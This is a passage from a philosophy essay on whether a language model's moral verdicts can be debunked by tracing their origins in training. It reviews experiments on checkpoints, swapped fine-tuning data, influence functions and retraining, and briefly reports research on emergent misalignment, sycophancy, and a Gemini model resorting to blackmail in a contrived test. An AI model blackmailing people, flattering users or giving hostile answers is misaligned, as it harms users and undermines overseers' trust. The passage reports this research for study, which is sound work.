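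Schwitzgebel thinks conscious experience is part of real belief, so he uses "belief*" for the same pattern without the conscious part. Roughly, a model has the belief* that P if it outputs P when asked, relies on P when P bears on something else, rarely outputs a denial of P or "I don't know", draws the obvious conclusions from P, and keeps doing all this until it gets evidence against P. A model with the belief* that reporting the friend is wrong would therefore give that verdict when asked, and would also raise the problem unprompted when asked to help with an email to the insurer.

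In early 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that models did not generally meet these conditions, although they did for common knowledge such as the capital of France. ChatGPT 4.5, for example, was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. More recent evidence is better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game, and how social science experiments turned out. They asked sixteen different questions about each case, including ones that called for a probability, a yes/no decision or a bet.

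They then tried to explain all the answers about a case with a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes/no decision *j*, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), α*ⱼ* is how far the question leans towards "yes" in general, and β*ⱼ* is how strongly the answer depends on the belief. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. Using two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

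Researchers could apply this method to moral verdicts, because it estimates *z* from the model's answers alone and needs no agreed moral truths. Huang's finding that models' ratings mostly agree with their free-text decisions is a modest start. But a high *z* would be ambiguous, because a model that always gives the answer most people would give is just as consistent as one that believes the act is wrong.

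On Schwitzgebel's account, how something came about doesn't affect whether it is a belief. But the belief can still be debunked. The man who took Joyce's pill really does believe that Napoleon lost, even though the pill undermines his belief.

A debunker may not need to settle whether models have beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and he leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a genuine belief. If a model's answers are guided by a quasi-belief about loyalty that arose in a way unconnected with moral truth, we have reason to distrust those answers whether or not the model genuinely believes them.

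It matters more which thing has the quasi-belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation, not to the model in the abstract. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs can change considerably as it reasons, so a model may end one conversation with a belief it lacks in others. If it gives a verdict after an hour of discussion, the discussion is part of the verdict's origins, and a study of the model's training would miss it.

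### Whether a quick answer is an intuition

When a model answers at once, without writing out any reasoning, its answer might seem to be an intuition. Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, gives a fairly general definition from the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga. You have an intuition that P when it seems to you that P, and this seeming is not the conscious result of inference, memory, sensory experience or someone else's testimony.

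The model easily meets the part of the definition that covers what an intuition is not, but so does a pocket calculator. It is harder to show that anything *seems* wrong to the model. Human intuitions can persist after we learn that they are wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, switching doors still seems pointless even to people who know that it doubles their chance of winning. A model would show something similar if a tendency towards one answer remained measurable after the model had correctly worked out another. This would make its quick answers more like intuitions, though it would not show that the model experiences anything.

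A quick answer may also involve inference that doesn't appear in the output. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for truth worked best at later layers when sentences were logically complex, which suggests that a model may judge the parts of a sentence before the whole. The answer can still count as an intuition, since Climenhaga excludes only conscious inference.

Quick answers also have different origins in humans and models. Greene distrusts people's quick response to the footbridge case because he attributes it to an emotional reaction that evolved long ago. A model's quick response comes from training on text that includes philosophy papers and court judgments, some of which may have taken months of thought. Its first answer could therefore repeat the conclusion of a careful argument. A debunker cannot assume that quick answers are the suspect ones and has to find out where each came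 from.

If the verdict is an intuition, debunking removes its weight as evidence. Herok doubts that ethicists treat having an intuition as evidence that it is true. They may start from an intuitive premise, such as that you shouldn't plug into a machine that simulates a happy life, but Herok denies that they offer its intuitiveness as a reason to accept it. If he is right, debunking the intuition does not directly weaken the published argument, though it would still matter to someone who privately accepts the premise only because it seems true.

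### Playing a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing a chatbot's behaviour as role play. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, explain the idea with Hamlet. We can say that Hamlet kills Polonius because he believes him to be Claudius, without supposing that the actor playing Hamlet believes this. On a more recent version, the persona selection view, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant.

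Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, also distinguishes a bare language model from the systems built on it. He finds it misleading to speak of a bare model's beliefs, since the model does nothing until someone uses it. He thinks it is a little closer to ordinary usage to speak of the beliefs of a chatbot, which acts and responds.

Suppose a novelist writes a priest who condemns informers. Whether the priest is justified within the story is separate from whether you should adopt his view, and it would be strange to adopt it because he holds it. If a chatbot's verdict is role play, its origins explain why the character has this opinion, and debunking it shows that the opinion is no evidence about what is right. But the novelist may have known a lot about informers, and the people whose writing and ratings formed the chatbot may have known a lot about friendship.

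Berger and Dung note that role play is hard to tell from real belief because a good performance resembles it. Some critics think there is nothing to decide, because a model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that tracking the truth may help a model predict the next word. The critics' argument is also an argument from origins, and *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) criticises debunking arguments against the idea that language models have minds.

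### The reader as the target

If the model believes nothing, an argument from the origins of its verdicts applies to the person who trusts it, as with the thermometer. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) allows for this kind of trust. It holds that we treat a chatbot's output as meaningful only in make-believe, yet can gain knowledge from it, somewhat as we do from a scientific instrument.

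How much the argument undermines a person's belief depends on how they relied on the model. If they deferred to it, they believe the verdict because the model gave it, so a dubious origin removes their support. But someone who read the model's reasons and found them good on reflection still has those reasons, just as Marx's arguments about alienation could be good even if his skin disease led him to them. Many people partly defer to the model and partly rely on its reasons.

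Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to find out which is more common. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 after finding that you could get $300 online. In their first study, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o and attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice moved their judgements about equally under both names.

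In the second study, 490 people first asked for advice from what they thought was an experimental chatbot. It gave half of them absurd answers, such as daily interpretive dance for a team whose members weren't doing their share. These people rated the chatbot far lower than the others did, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them just as much. Telling users that a model's moral verdicts have a dubious origin might similarly lower their opinion of the model without making them less likely to follow it.

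The third study gave 663 people a recommendation to take the selfish option, accompanied by sensible reasons, a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. The recommendation with the neutral restatement was about as persuasive as the one with sensible reasons, and moved people about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale. Ridiculous reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this last result and treat it cautiously. They conclude that people accept a recommendation because the model made it, as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong.

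The restatement also reminded people that the laptop would sell for more online, so some may have thought again and changed their own minds. Answering twice can't be the whole cause, because the group with ridiculous reasons moved in the opposite direction. The effects are also modest, and the third study tested only selfish advice. Still, in an independent 2026 study using a sacrificial dilemma, Krügel and colleagues found that adding a justification made advice no more persuasive. Many users probably defer to the model to some extent, and to that extent an argument against its verdict is an argument against their own belief.

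| Reading of the verdict | Target | What successful debunking would show |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | The weight of the seeming as evidence | That reporting the friend seems wrong to the model is no reason to think it wrong |
| Belief or quasi-belief | The state or pattern that guides the model's answers | The verdict lacks support, and so does other advice that depends on it |
| Behaviour, including role play | The assumption that the output is evidence about morality | The output shows how training formed the model or character, and not what is right |
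| Any of these, when a reader defers | The reader's own belief | The reader should be less confident, unless they have other grounds |
| Any of these, when a reader weighs the reasons | Whatever part of the reader's confidence came from the model's endorsement | That part goes, and the reasons stand or fall on their merits |

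## Tracing a verdict to a stage of training

A debunker has to say what produced the model's verdict about the friend, whether that verdict is a belief or a mere pattern of output. *The evolution of moral belief* (Dale 2022) defends a moderate version of the evolutionary explanation of human morality. Some of the evidence comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together and hardly ever married each other, although nobody told them not to. This suggests an evolved aversion to sex with the people one grew up with. But researchers had to rely on a case they hadn't arranged, and they couldn't raise the same children again in separate homes.

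With a language model, researchers can do the equivalent. There are four main methods for tracing a verdict, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

- comparing copies of the model saved at different stages
- swapping fine-tuning data between models (fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, including instruction tuning and preference training)
- attributing outputs to particular training documents
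- retraining the model on altered data

Attribution gives the most specific answers, but they are only estimates until someone confirms them by retraining.

### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. If reporting your friend is acceptable according to the base model but wrong according to the instruction-tuned checkpoint, the second verdict appeared during instruction tuning. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer publishes the checkpoints. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 do so, and these models' training data are also known.

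*Value Drifts*, which found that instruction tuning largely sets a model's stances, used this method. The researchers trained four base models and put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to successive checkpoints. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. For each stance *s*, the drift was

*M*ₛ = *v*ₛ(end) − *v*ₛ(start)

where *v*ₛ is the average probability of that stance. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Most of this happened in the first 9% of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, neutrality rose by only 0.01 and support for immigration rose by 0.15.

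Nobody designed either dataset to teach views on immigration. But 67% of the relevant examples in Alpaca were supportive, while 72% of those in WildChat were neutral, probably because WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A developer who chose between the datasets for some technical reason would have changed the model's politics by accident.

The effect of preference training depended on the algorithm, even when the paired responses expressed opposite values. Direct preference optimization strengthened a stance the model already favoured, but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite stance. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises departures from the starting model, barely changed the model's stances.

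Averages can hide changes like these. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a small OLMo model's social bias score stayed close to 0.6 from instruction tuning onwards. The model's answers to individual items could still have changed. Huang and Cai (2026) found in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* that models' overall tendency to give in to users on moral cases usually predates instruction tuning, but that later training mostly determines which cases they give in on.

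A checkpoint comparison also shows only when a disposition appeared. An earlier stage of training may have determined how the model would respond to the later one.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested for this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by studying cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. They asked a model how much to allocate to some purpose, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between its average answers to the two versions, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

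Itzhak and colleagues used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The original developers had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples. They tested the resulting twelve models for 32 biases. Models tuned on the same dataset should resemble each other whatever their base if the biases come from the instruction data, while models with the same base should resemble each other whatever their instruction data if the biases come from the base model.

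To compare the models, they treated each one's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space, and measured how well the points formed groups. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for a single model is

*s* = (*d*ₒₜₕₑᵣ − *d*ₒwₙ) / max(*d*ₒₜₕₑᵣ, *d*ₒwₙ)

where *d*ₒwₙ is its average distance from the models in its own group and *d*ₒₜₕₑᵣ its average distance from those in the other group. The average score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. A perfect grouping would score 1, so the models' bases mattered more than their instruction data, but the groups were loose. Individual biases also varied between seeds, and some were strong in one run and nearly absent in another. One training run is therefore weak evidence about the origin of one bias.

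The scores for belief bias, in which prior beliefs distort judgements about whether an argument is valid, show why a swap is better evidence than a checkpoint comparison. On one test the two base models scored close to zero, at 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones, so the base model apparently determined which way instruction tuning would push the score. A checkpoint comparison would have attributed the bias to the instruction data, because the base models showed almost none before tuning.

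OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the text they learned from. To save money, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Both choices could have made instruction tuning look less important than it is. But the researchers found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fully fine-tuned.

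### From cognitive biases to moral verdicts

This result may not carry over to moral verdicts. Developers care how their models answer moral questions and choose training examples accordingly, but they probably give little thought to anchoring. *Value Drifts* also reports a contrary result, in which both Llama and Qwen models became more neutral when trained on WildChat. On those topics, sharing instruction data made models with different bases more alike.

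Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares two released frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, with versions given only instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) after pretraining. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on safety tests, including a set of dilemmas about alignment, so reinforcement learning seems to have added little to these behaviours. However, the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning, and the researchers warn against applying the result to other model families.

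In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, the same team trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's instruction data instead of the usual data. After its usual instruction tuning, the model sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived test and sometimes doubts that the year is really 2026. Both traits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers to the OLMo prompts, but not when the team used the answers that came with them. A third trait, expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended on the prompts, and apparently on the base model, but hardly at all on the source of the answers.

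Since a single model's traits can have such different origins, each moral disposition needs its own test. Itzhak and colleagues' work is a good reason to include the base model in that test, but not to assume that the disposition comes from pretraining.

### Attributing a verdict to documents

Suppose we suspect that an advice column about informers taught the model its verdict. Ideally we would train the model again without the column, but nobody can afford to do this for every document. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains the usual substitute, which estimates the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight. The influence of example *m* on a behaviour φ is approximately

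*I*ₘ = −∇φᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

Here φ could be the model's probability of condemning the report. ∇φ is the direction of change in the model's internal numbers that raises φ fastest, and −∇ℓₘ is the direction in which training on the example pushes them. **H** describes how steeply the total training error rises when the numbers change. The influence is large and positive when the example pushes the model towards the behaviour after correcting for **H**.

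Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, checked such estimates by retraining. They fine-tuned an OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a broad set of questions were harmful. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth estimated to be least influential raised it to almost 55%. The estimates were informative, but the most influential examples differed between models, so a debunker can't assume that the documents behind a verdict in an open model also explain it in a closed one.

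Attribution also fails when the differences between documents are too small. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tried attribution on pairs of short passages about animal welfare that differed in one feature, such as whether they used moral vocabulary. The estimates were unstable, so the researchers instead fine-tuned models on 100 passages of each kind. Passages that asserted a moral position strengthened the models' preference for animal welfare more than passages that described the same situation neutrally.

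A more basic problem is that many documents may each be enough to produce the same disposition. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him, it doesn't follow that neither of them killed him. Google DeepMind found something similar with the blackmail. About 5% of the 10,000 prompts led to role play, and replacing Gemini's answers to these with OLMo's removed the behaviour, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, if a debunker deletes every advice column about informers and sees no change, the columns may still have contributed to the verdict.

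*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose an attribution method because it supports the claim they want to make. Debunkers should choose their method before they see its results.

### Retraining with altered data

The strongest test is to change the pretraining data and train the model again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* to find out whether stories about dangerous AI make models behave dangerously. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and changed only the material about AI. Each run took roughly 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip. The test questions offered a good and a bad course of action, for example in designing the model's own successor.

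The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, which made up 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%. The documents described situations like those in the test, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

All the models then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen the good examples still chose badly only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. So pretraining's effect on a disposition can last through the later stages. But adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad choices to 51% in the base model, and after the later training this model chose badly less often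 than the one trained on ordinary data.

To test the verdict about the friend, researchers could similarly change what the pretraining text says about loyalty and informers. A more drastic experiment is to train a model on entirely different text. *Introducing talkie* presents a model trained only on English text from before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had people predict whether this model or GPT-5.5 would call various morally contested situations good or bad. They caution that no available modern model differs from the pre-1931 model only in the date its data end, so we can't attribute every difference in the models' answers to the period. Still, old text can clearly transmit old prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that a small model trained on Polish text from before 1918, when given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia",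 continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper.

### How easily a disposition could have been otherwise

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mixture of opinions in fine-tuning data. For one experiment they chose survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and trained base models on eleven mixtures, from entirely one side to entirely the other. They measured each model's leaning as

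*A* = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ count its matches with each group's majority answer. On questions that the training had covered, models that answered directly exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples favoured one side, more than 70% of these matches did too. Reasoning before answering largely removed the exaggeration.

The order of training also mattered. A second round of instruction tuning on balanced data could erase an existing leaning, but direct preference optimization on balanced data left it almost unchanged. So a moral disposition may become harder to change later in training, or some training methods may change it more easily than others.

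Training on something unrelated can also change a disposition. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with security flaws, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would give people unsafe code without telling them.

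Fine-tuning can also change a model's moral dispositions. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) scored models on the categories of moral foundations theory. Narrow fine-tuning moved the average score from −0.32 to about zero, and training meant to restore good behaviour moved it back to −0.24. The average for authority hardly changed.

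Fine-tuning on a small dataset may change many verdicts at once by selecting a different character that the model had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any narrow fine-tuning. Suppressing them during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested, because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

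Not every model is so easily changed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training earlier usually prevented it. Every model that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned, so the risk probably depends on the data and the amount of training as well as the model. Some dispositions also look fairly robust. Before any fine-tuning, both of Brazilek and Dunn's base models preferred the answer favouring animal welfare on 48 of 50 questions. The smaller model's average preference was 0.77 on their scale, and no feature of the passages made a difference of more than 0.19, although larger datasets might have a greater effect.

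The debunker should say which changes would have reversed the verdict. A verdict that depends on an arbitrary choice between two instruction datasets is much more contingent than one that would change only if people had written very different books. Whether contingency counts against a verdict at all depends on the epistemic premise.

### What outsiders cannot trace

For most commercial models, the developer does not publish the base model, the intermediate checkpoints or the training data. Outsiders can compare the finished models, but many different training histories could explain what they find. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* found systematic differences between companies that are consistent with an effect of instruction tuning and preference training, but it could not establish that cause. The paper also suggests that its results on loyalty arise because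 dilemmas about loyalty often set it against honesty, and companies train their models to be honest.

In the insurance example, if a model's answer is that you should report your friend, its developer's training in honesty may have outweighed a loyalty it had learned from human text. To test this, we would need the model's answers from before that training. Asking the finished model doesn't help, because it has no record of them.

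Published weights, the numbers that make up a model, can help trace a verdict even when the training data are secret. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) could identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning from how it changed a model's internal activity. This probably works less well for the large, mixed datasets that developers use to make an assistant.

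Even a model's complete training data may not reveal where a disposition came from. Developers often train one model on answers written by another, and Liu and colleagues found that this passes on the first model's leanings even when the data contain no questions about opinions. Searching the second model's training data for political content would turn up nothing. The OLMo instruction data that Google DeepMind used contained answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, whose developers have not published their full training data, so part of OLMo's history is hidden even though it is an unusually open model.

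## Judging whether an influence is unrelated to moral truth

Suppose a developer traces its model's verdict that reporting a friend is wrong to a few thousand instruction examples, and finds that a copy trained without them does not produce that verdict. This establishes the causal premise, but it does not yet undermine the verdict, because the people who wrote the examples may have been good judges of what friends owe each other. A debunker also needs the epistemic premise that the process behind the verdict does not track moral truth.

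Kahane's doting mother is an easy case of an influence unrelated to the truth, because she would admire her son whatever he did. Philosophers have used at least four standards for calling an influence "off track" in this way, and an influence on a model's verdict can be off track by one standard but not by another.

### Four standards for "off track"

On one standard, an influence is off track if the model would have given the same verdict even if the verdict had been false. To apply this standard, we need a case in which reporting the friend is not wrong. Suppose the insurer has blamed an innocent clerk for the padded figures, and she will lose her job unless someone speaks up. Most people would say that you may report your friend in this case. If the model still says reporting is wrong, its verdict probably doesn't depend on what makes reporting wrong. Experimenters can run hundreds of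 such pairs of cases, and a model that sees each case in a new conversation can't adjust its second answer to fit its first, as a person might.

The test works for verdicts on cases but not for the principles behind them. Kahane mentions the claim that it is wrong to set fire to cats for fun, which we might say we simply know. Many philosophers would add that if this claim is true, it could not have been false so long as cats feel pain. On that view, there is no situation in which to run the test. We could try to imagine one where only the morality is different and cats and fire are the same, but everyone would still believe what they believe now. Every basic moral belief would fail this version of the test, as would the belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

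Joyce's standard casts doubt on a belief if our best explanation of why people hold it never assumes that it is true. A language model's verdicts fail this standard too easily if we look only at the training, because the truth may help explain why people wrote the training text, as it does with the capital of France. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because you remember that the baby's name is Owen. Your memory explains your belief and is also a good reason for it, since the baby's sex presumably influenced the choice of name. We likewise have to trace a model's verdict back through the text to the people who wrote it, and ask why they thought it wrong to report a friend.

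If a moral belief is suspect whenever moral truth played no part in causing it, then every moral belief may be suspect. Some realists, whom Street calls non-naturalists, hold that moral facts can't cause anything. On their view, no moral truth helps to cause any moral belief, in people or in language models. But a missing causal link isn't enough to show that an influence is unrelated to moral truth. Tomorrow's sunrise doesn't cause today's belief that the sun will rise, and we don't distrust that belief.

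Street's own test is whether a belief would be true only by coincidence. If an influence has no relation to moral truth, a belief it produced could still be true, but only through luck that would be "astoundingly convenient" for the realist. For a model, we can ask whether its verdicts match human opinion by coincidence, and whether human opinion matches the truth by coincidence. The first match is no coincidence, because training aimed at it. The second is the old problem about people, and whatever answer we give for them also applies to the model. Influences added on top of human opinion raise a separate problem. In *Value Drifts*, for example, a model picked up neutrality on immigration from an evasive dataset. If neutrality happens to be the right stance, the model adopted it by luck.

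Street says her dilemma works for any causal influence that meets two conditions. The influence must be extensive enough to put our values in general doubt, and its effects must have a better scientific explanation than that it tracked the truth. A model's training as a whole is certainly extensive enough, but the second condition has to be checked separately for each influence. It probably holds for the evasive dataset, though it is less clear whether it holds for the memoirs of people who informed on their friends and regretted it.

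The remaining standard is contingency, meaning that the believer would have thought otherwise with a different upbringing. Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* gives the example of a person who may suspect that they would be less liberal if they hadn't grown up in a liberal household. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* treats such discoveries as possible evidence about how well you have reasoned, rather than about the question itself. Retraining a model can sometimes show whether different training would have changed its verdicts.

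The fact that a belief could have turned out differently is, alone, a weak reason to doubt it. Street contrasts a belief about American presidents learned in school with one planted by a hypnotist. You might have gone to a worse school and learned something false, but that is no reason to distrust the teacher you had. Similarly, a model trained only on flat-earth pamphlets would presumably describe the earth as flat, but this doesn't count against the models that describe it as round.

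Andreas Mogensen has argued that when contingency undermines a belief, it does so because of what disagreement shows. His argument fits language models well. Two copies of one base model, tuned on datasets that their developers picked for technical reasons, might disagree about whether it is wrong to report the friend. One of them must be mistaken, and if we have no idea which dataset produces more accurate verdicts, we have no reason to side with either. Across all the cases where the two contradict each other, exactly one is right each time, so their average accuracy is 50%, whatever the moral truth is.

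We usually have some idea which teacher was better. In *Not So Irrelevant*, Brinkerhoff points out that a person's social identity can be evidence of accuracy as well as error, since people in some positions may notice what others miss. Training a model on a lot of testimony from people whose friends had informed on them might distort its view of informing or improve it.

Nor would a verdict be safe if every training history led to it, since human beings wrote every available corpus.

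### Partial debunking in numbers

Most influences probably make a verdict somewhat less reliable, although all four standards make it sound as if an influence either tracks the truth or doesn't. Kahane suggests that a partial influence calls for a "proportional lowering of justification". Probability theory gives one way to work out how much to lower it.

Suppose we want to know whether an act is wrong, and that before asking the model we give this a probability *p*. The model says "wrong" of a proportion *a* of the acts that really are wrong, and of a proportion *c* of the acts that are permissible. Once it has said "wrong", the probability that the act is wrong becomes

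*ap* / (*ap* + *c*(1 − *p*))

Let *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.3. If 100 of 200 acts are wrong, the model condemns 90 of the wrong acts and 30 of the permissible ones. Of its 120 condemnations, 90 are correct, so a condemnation raises the probability that an act is wrong from 0.5 to 0.75.

Suppose an influence in training makes the model more censorious, so that *a* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.8. It condemns 95 of the wrong acts and 80 of the permissible ones. Only 95 of its 175 condemnations are correct, so a condemnation raises the probability that an act is wrong to about 0.54. The model catches slightly more wrong acts than before, but its condemnations are now almost useless as evidence.

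If the influence were so strong that the model condemned wrong and permissible acts equally often, the figure would be 0.5, the same as before the model gave its verdict. So debunking a verdict does not support the opposite verdict. The model's "wrong" would be evidence that an act is permissible only if the model condemned permissible acts more often than wrong ones.

When the censorious model calls an act permissible, there is still an 80% chance that it is right, down from 87.5%. Likewise, if even the doting mother admits that her son behaved badly, he probably did. So a debunker who shows that a model leans towards condemnation has a strong case against its condemnations but a much weaker one against its verdicts that an act is permissible.

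We also lose less by learning about the influence if we have other good reasons to believe the verdict, because we then rely less on the model. If those reasons had already made it 90% likely that the act was wrong, the original model's verdict would have raised this to about 96%, and the censorious model's verdict would raise it to about 91%.

The difficulty is that someone has to decide which acts are permissible before we can find that a model condemns 30% of them. Counting verdicts shows that the model went from 120 condemnations to 175, but not whether its verdicts became more accurate. We can learn something from a weaker assumption, though it is still a moral one. If we assume that about half of the 200 acts are wrong, without saying which, then at most about 100 of the 175 condemnations, or 57%, can be correct.

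### Whether the premise assumes what it doubts

Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* turns this difficulty into an objection to the global arguments. The debunker says that evolution favours useful beliefs, and that useful moral beliefs differ from true ones. One reason to think they differ is that racial discrimination is wrong, while evolution may have favoured suspicion of people who look different. But this reason relies on a moral belief, and the debunker has asked us to set all moral beliefs aside. If we assume nothing about morality, it could be about anything, including survival and the care of children, so we can't tell how likely evolution was to lead us astray.

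Street asks us, with good reason, to set moral beliefs aside. Otherwise a realist could argue that survival is good, that evolution led us to think so, and that evolution therefore led us toward the moral truth. Street calls this argument "trivially question-begging". Vavova agrees that it would be illegitimate, but she thinks the same rule stops the debunker from showing that evolution has led us astray.

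A debunker might make the more modest claim that we have no independent reason to think our moral beliefs are true, even if she can't show that they are mistaken. Street observes that there are countless coherent moral systems, and that it would be a striking coincidence if ours were the right one. Vavova replies that demanding an independent reason would also rule out perception. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside everything we have learned through the senses, we have nothing left to check them with. We would also have to set aside the theory of evolution. Vavova compares the demand to treating beliefs as guilty until proven innocent. She thinks we should instead keep a belief unless we have good reason to think it mistaken.

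Vavova seems right about the global arguments, but her objection is much weaker against an argument about one model. Someone who doubts a model's verdict can keep her own moral beliefs and judge the model by them. If the suspected influence was added, like the evasive dataset, it never acted on her, so her beliefs are independent of it. But an inherited influence may have affected her too. If evolution distorted what people wrote about friendship, it may also have distorted the beliefs she would use to detect the error.

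Vavova's rule of thumb is that the more a debunking argument calls into question, the weaker it is likely to be, because it leaves us with less to judge it by. In her example, you should worry if Anne disagrees with you about abortion, since she shares the rest of your moral outlook, but much less if Clarisse does, since she is a psychopath who disagrees with you about every other moral matter too.

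Her example of an argument that should work is about hiring. Studies have found that people favour a CV with a stereotypically white name, such as Emily, over an identical one with a stereotypically black name, such as Lakisha. Hardly anyone thinks that a name bears on a candidate's merits, so a recruiter who learns of this pattern has good reason to distrust their own preference for Emily. If a model condemned reporting Emily but permitted reporting Lakisha for the same fraud, we could discount those verdicts in the same way. This assumes that a friend's name makes no moral difference, which almost nobody disputes.

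In both examples, the pattern alone is enough to reveal the mistake, without a story about origins, and Vavova concludes that evolutionary stories typically add nothing. When Greene and Singer object that we care too little about distant children, she says, their objection rests on the thought that distance doesn't matter, which we could have reached by reflection alone. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, disagrees about the global arguments, holding that their success depends on what evolution actually did to our moral judgements.

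A simpler reason to care about the origins of a model's verdicts is that they can help us judge those verdicts even when we disagree about what matters morally. People agree that names are irrelevant, but they disagree about whether you have a stronger duty to keep quiet for a friend than for a stranger, so a pattern of verdicts that favours friends doesn't by itself show whether the model is reliable. But if the pattern came from customer-service scripts written to make the assistant sound warm, even someone undecided about loyalty would have a reason to give the model's verdicts less weight. Knowing the origin may also help us predict which untested cases the model will judge unreliably.

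### How far the premise spreads

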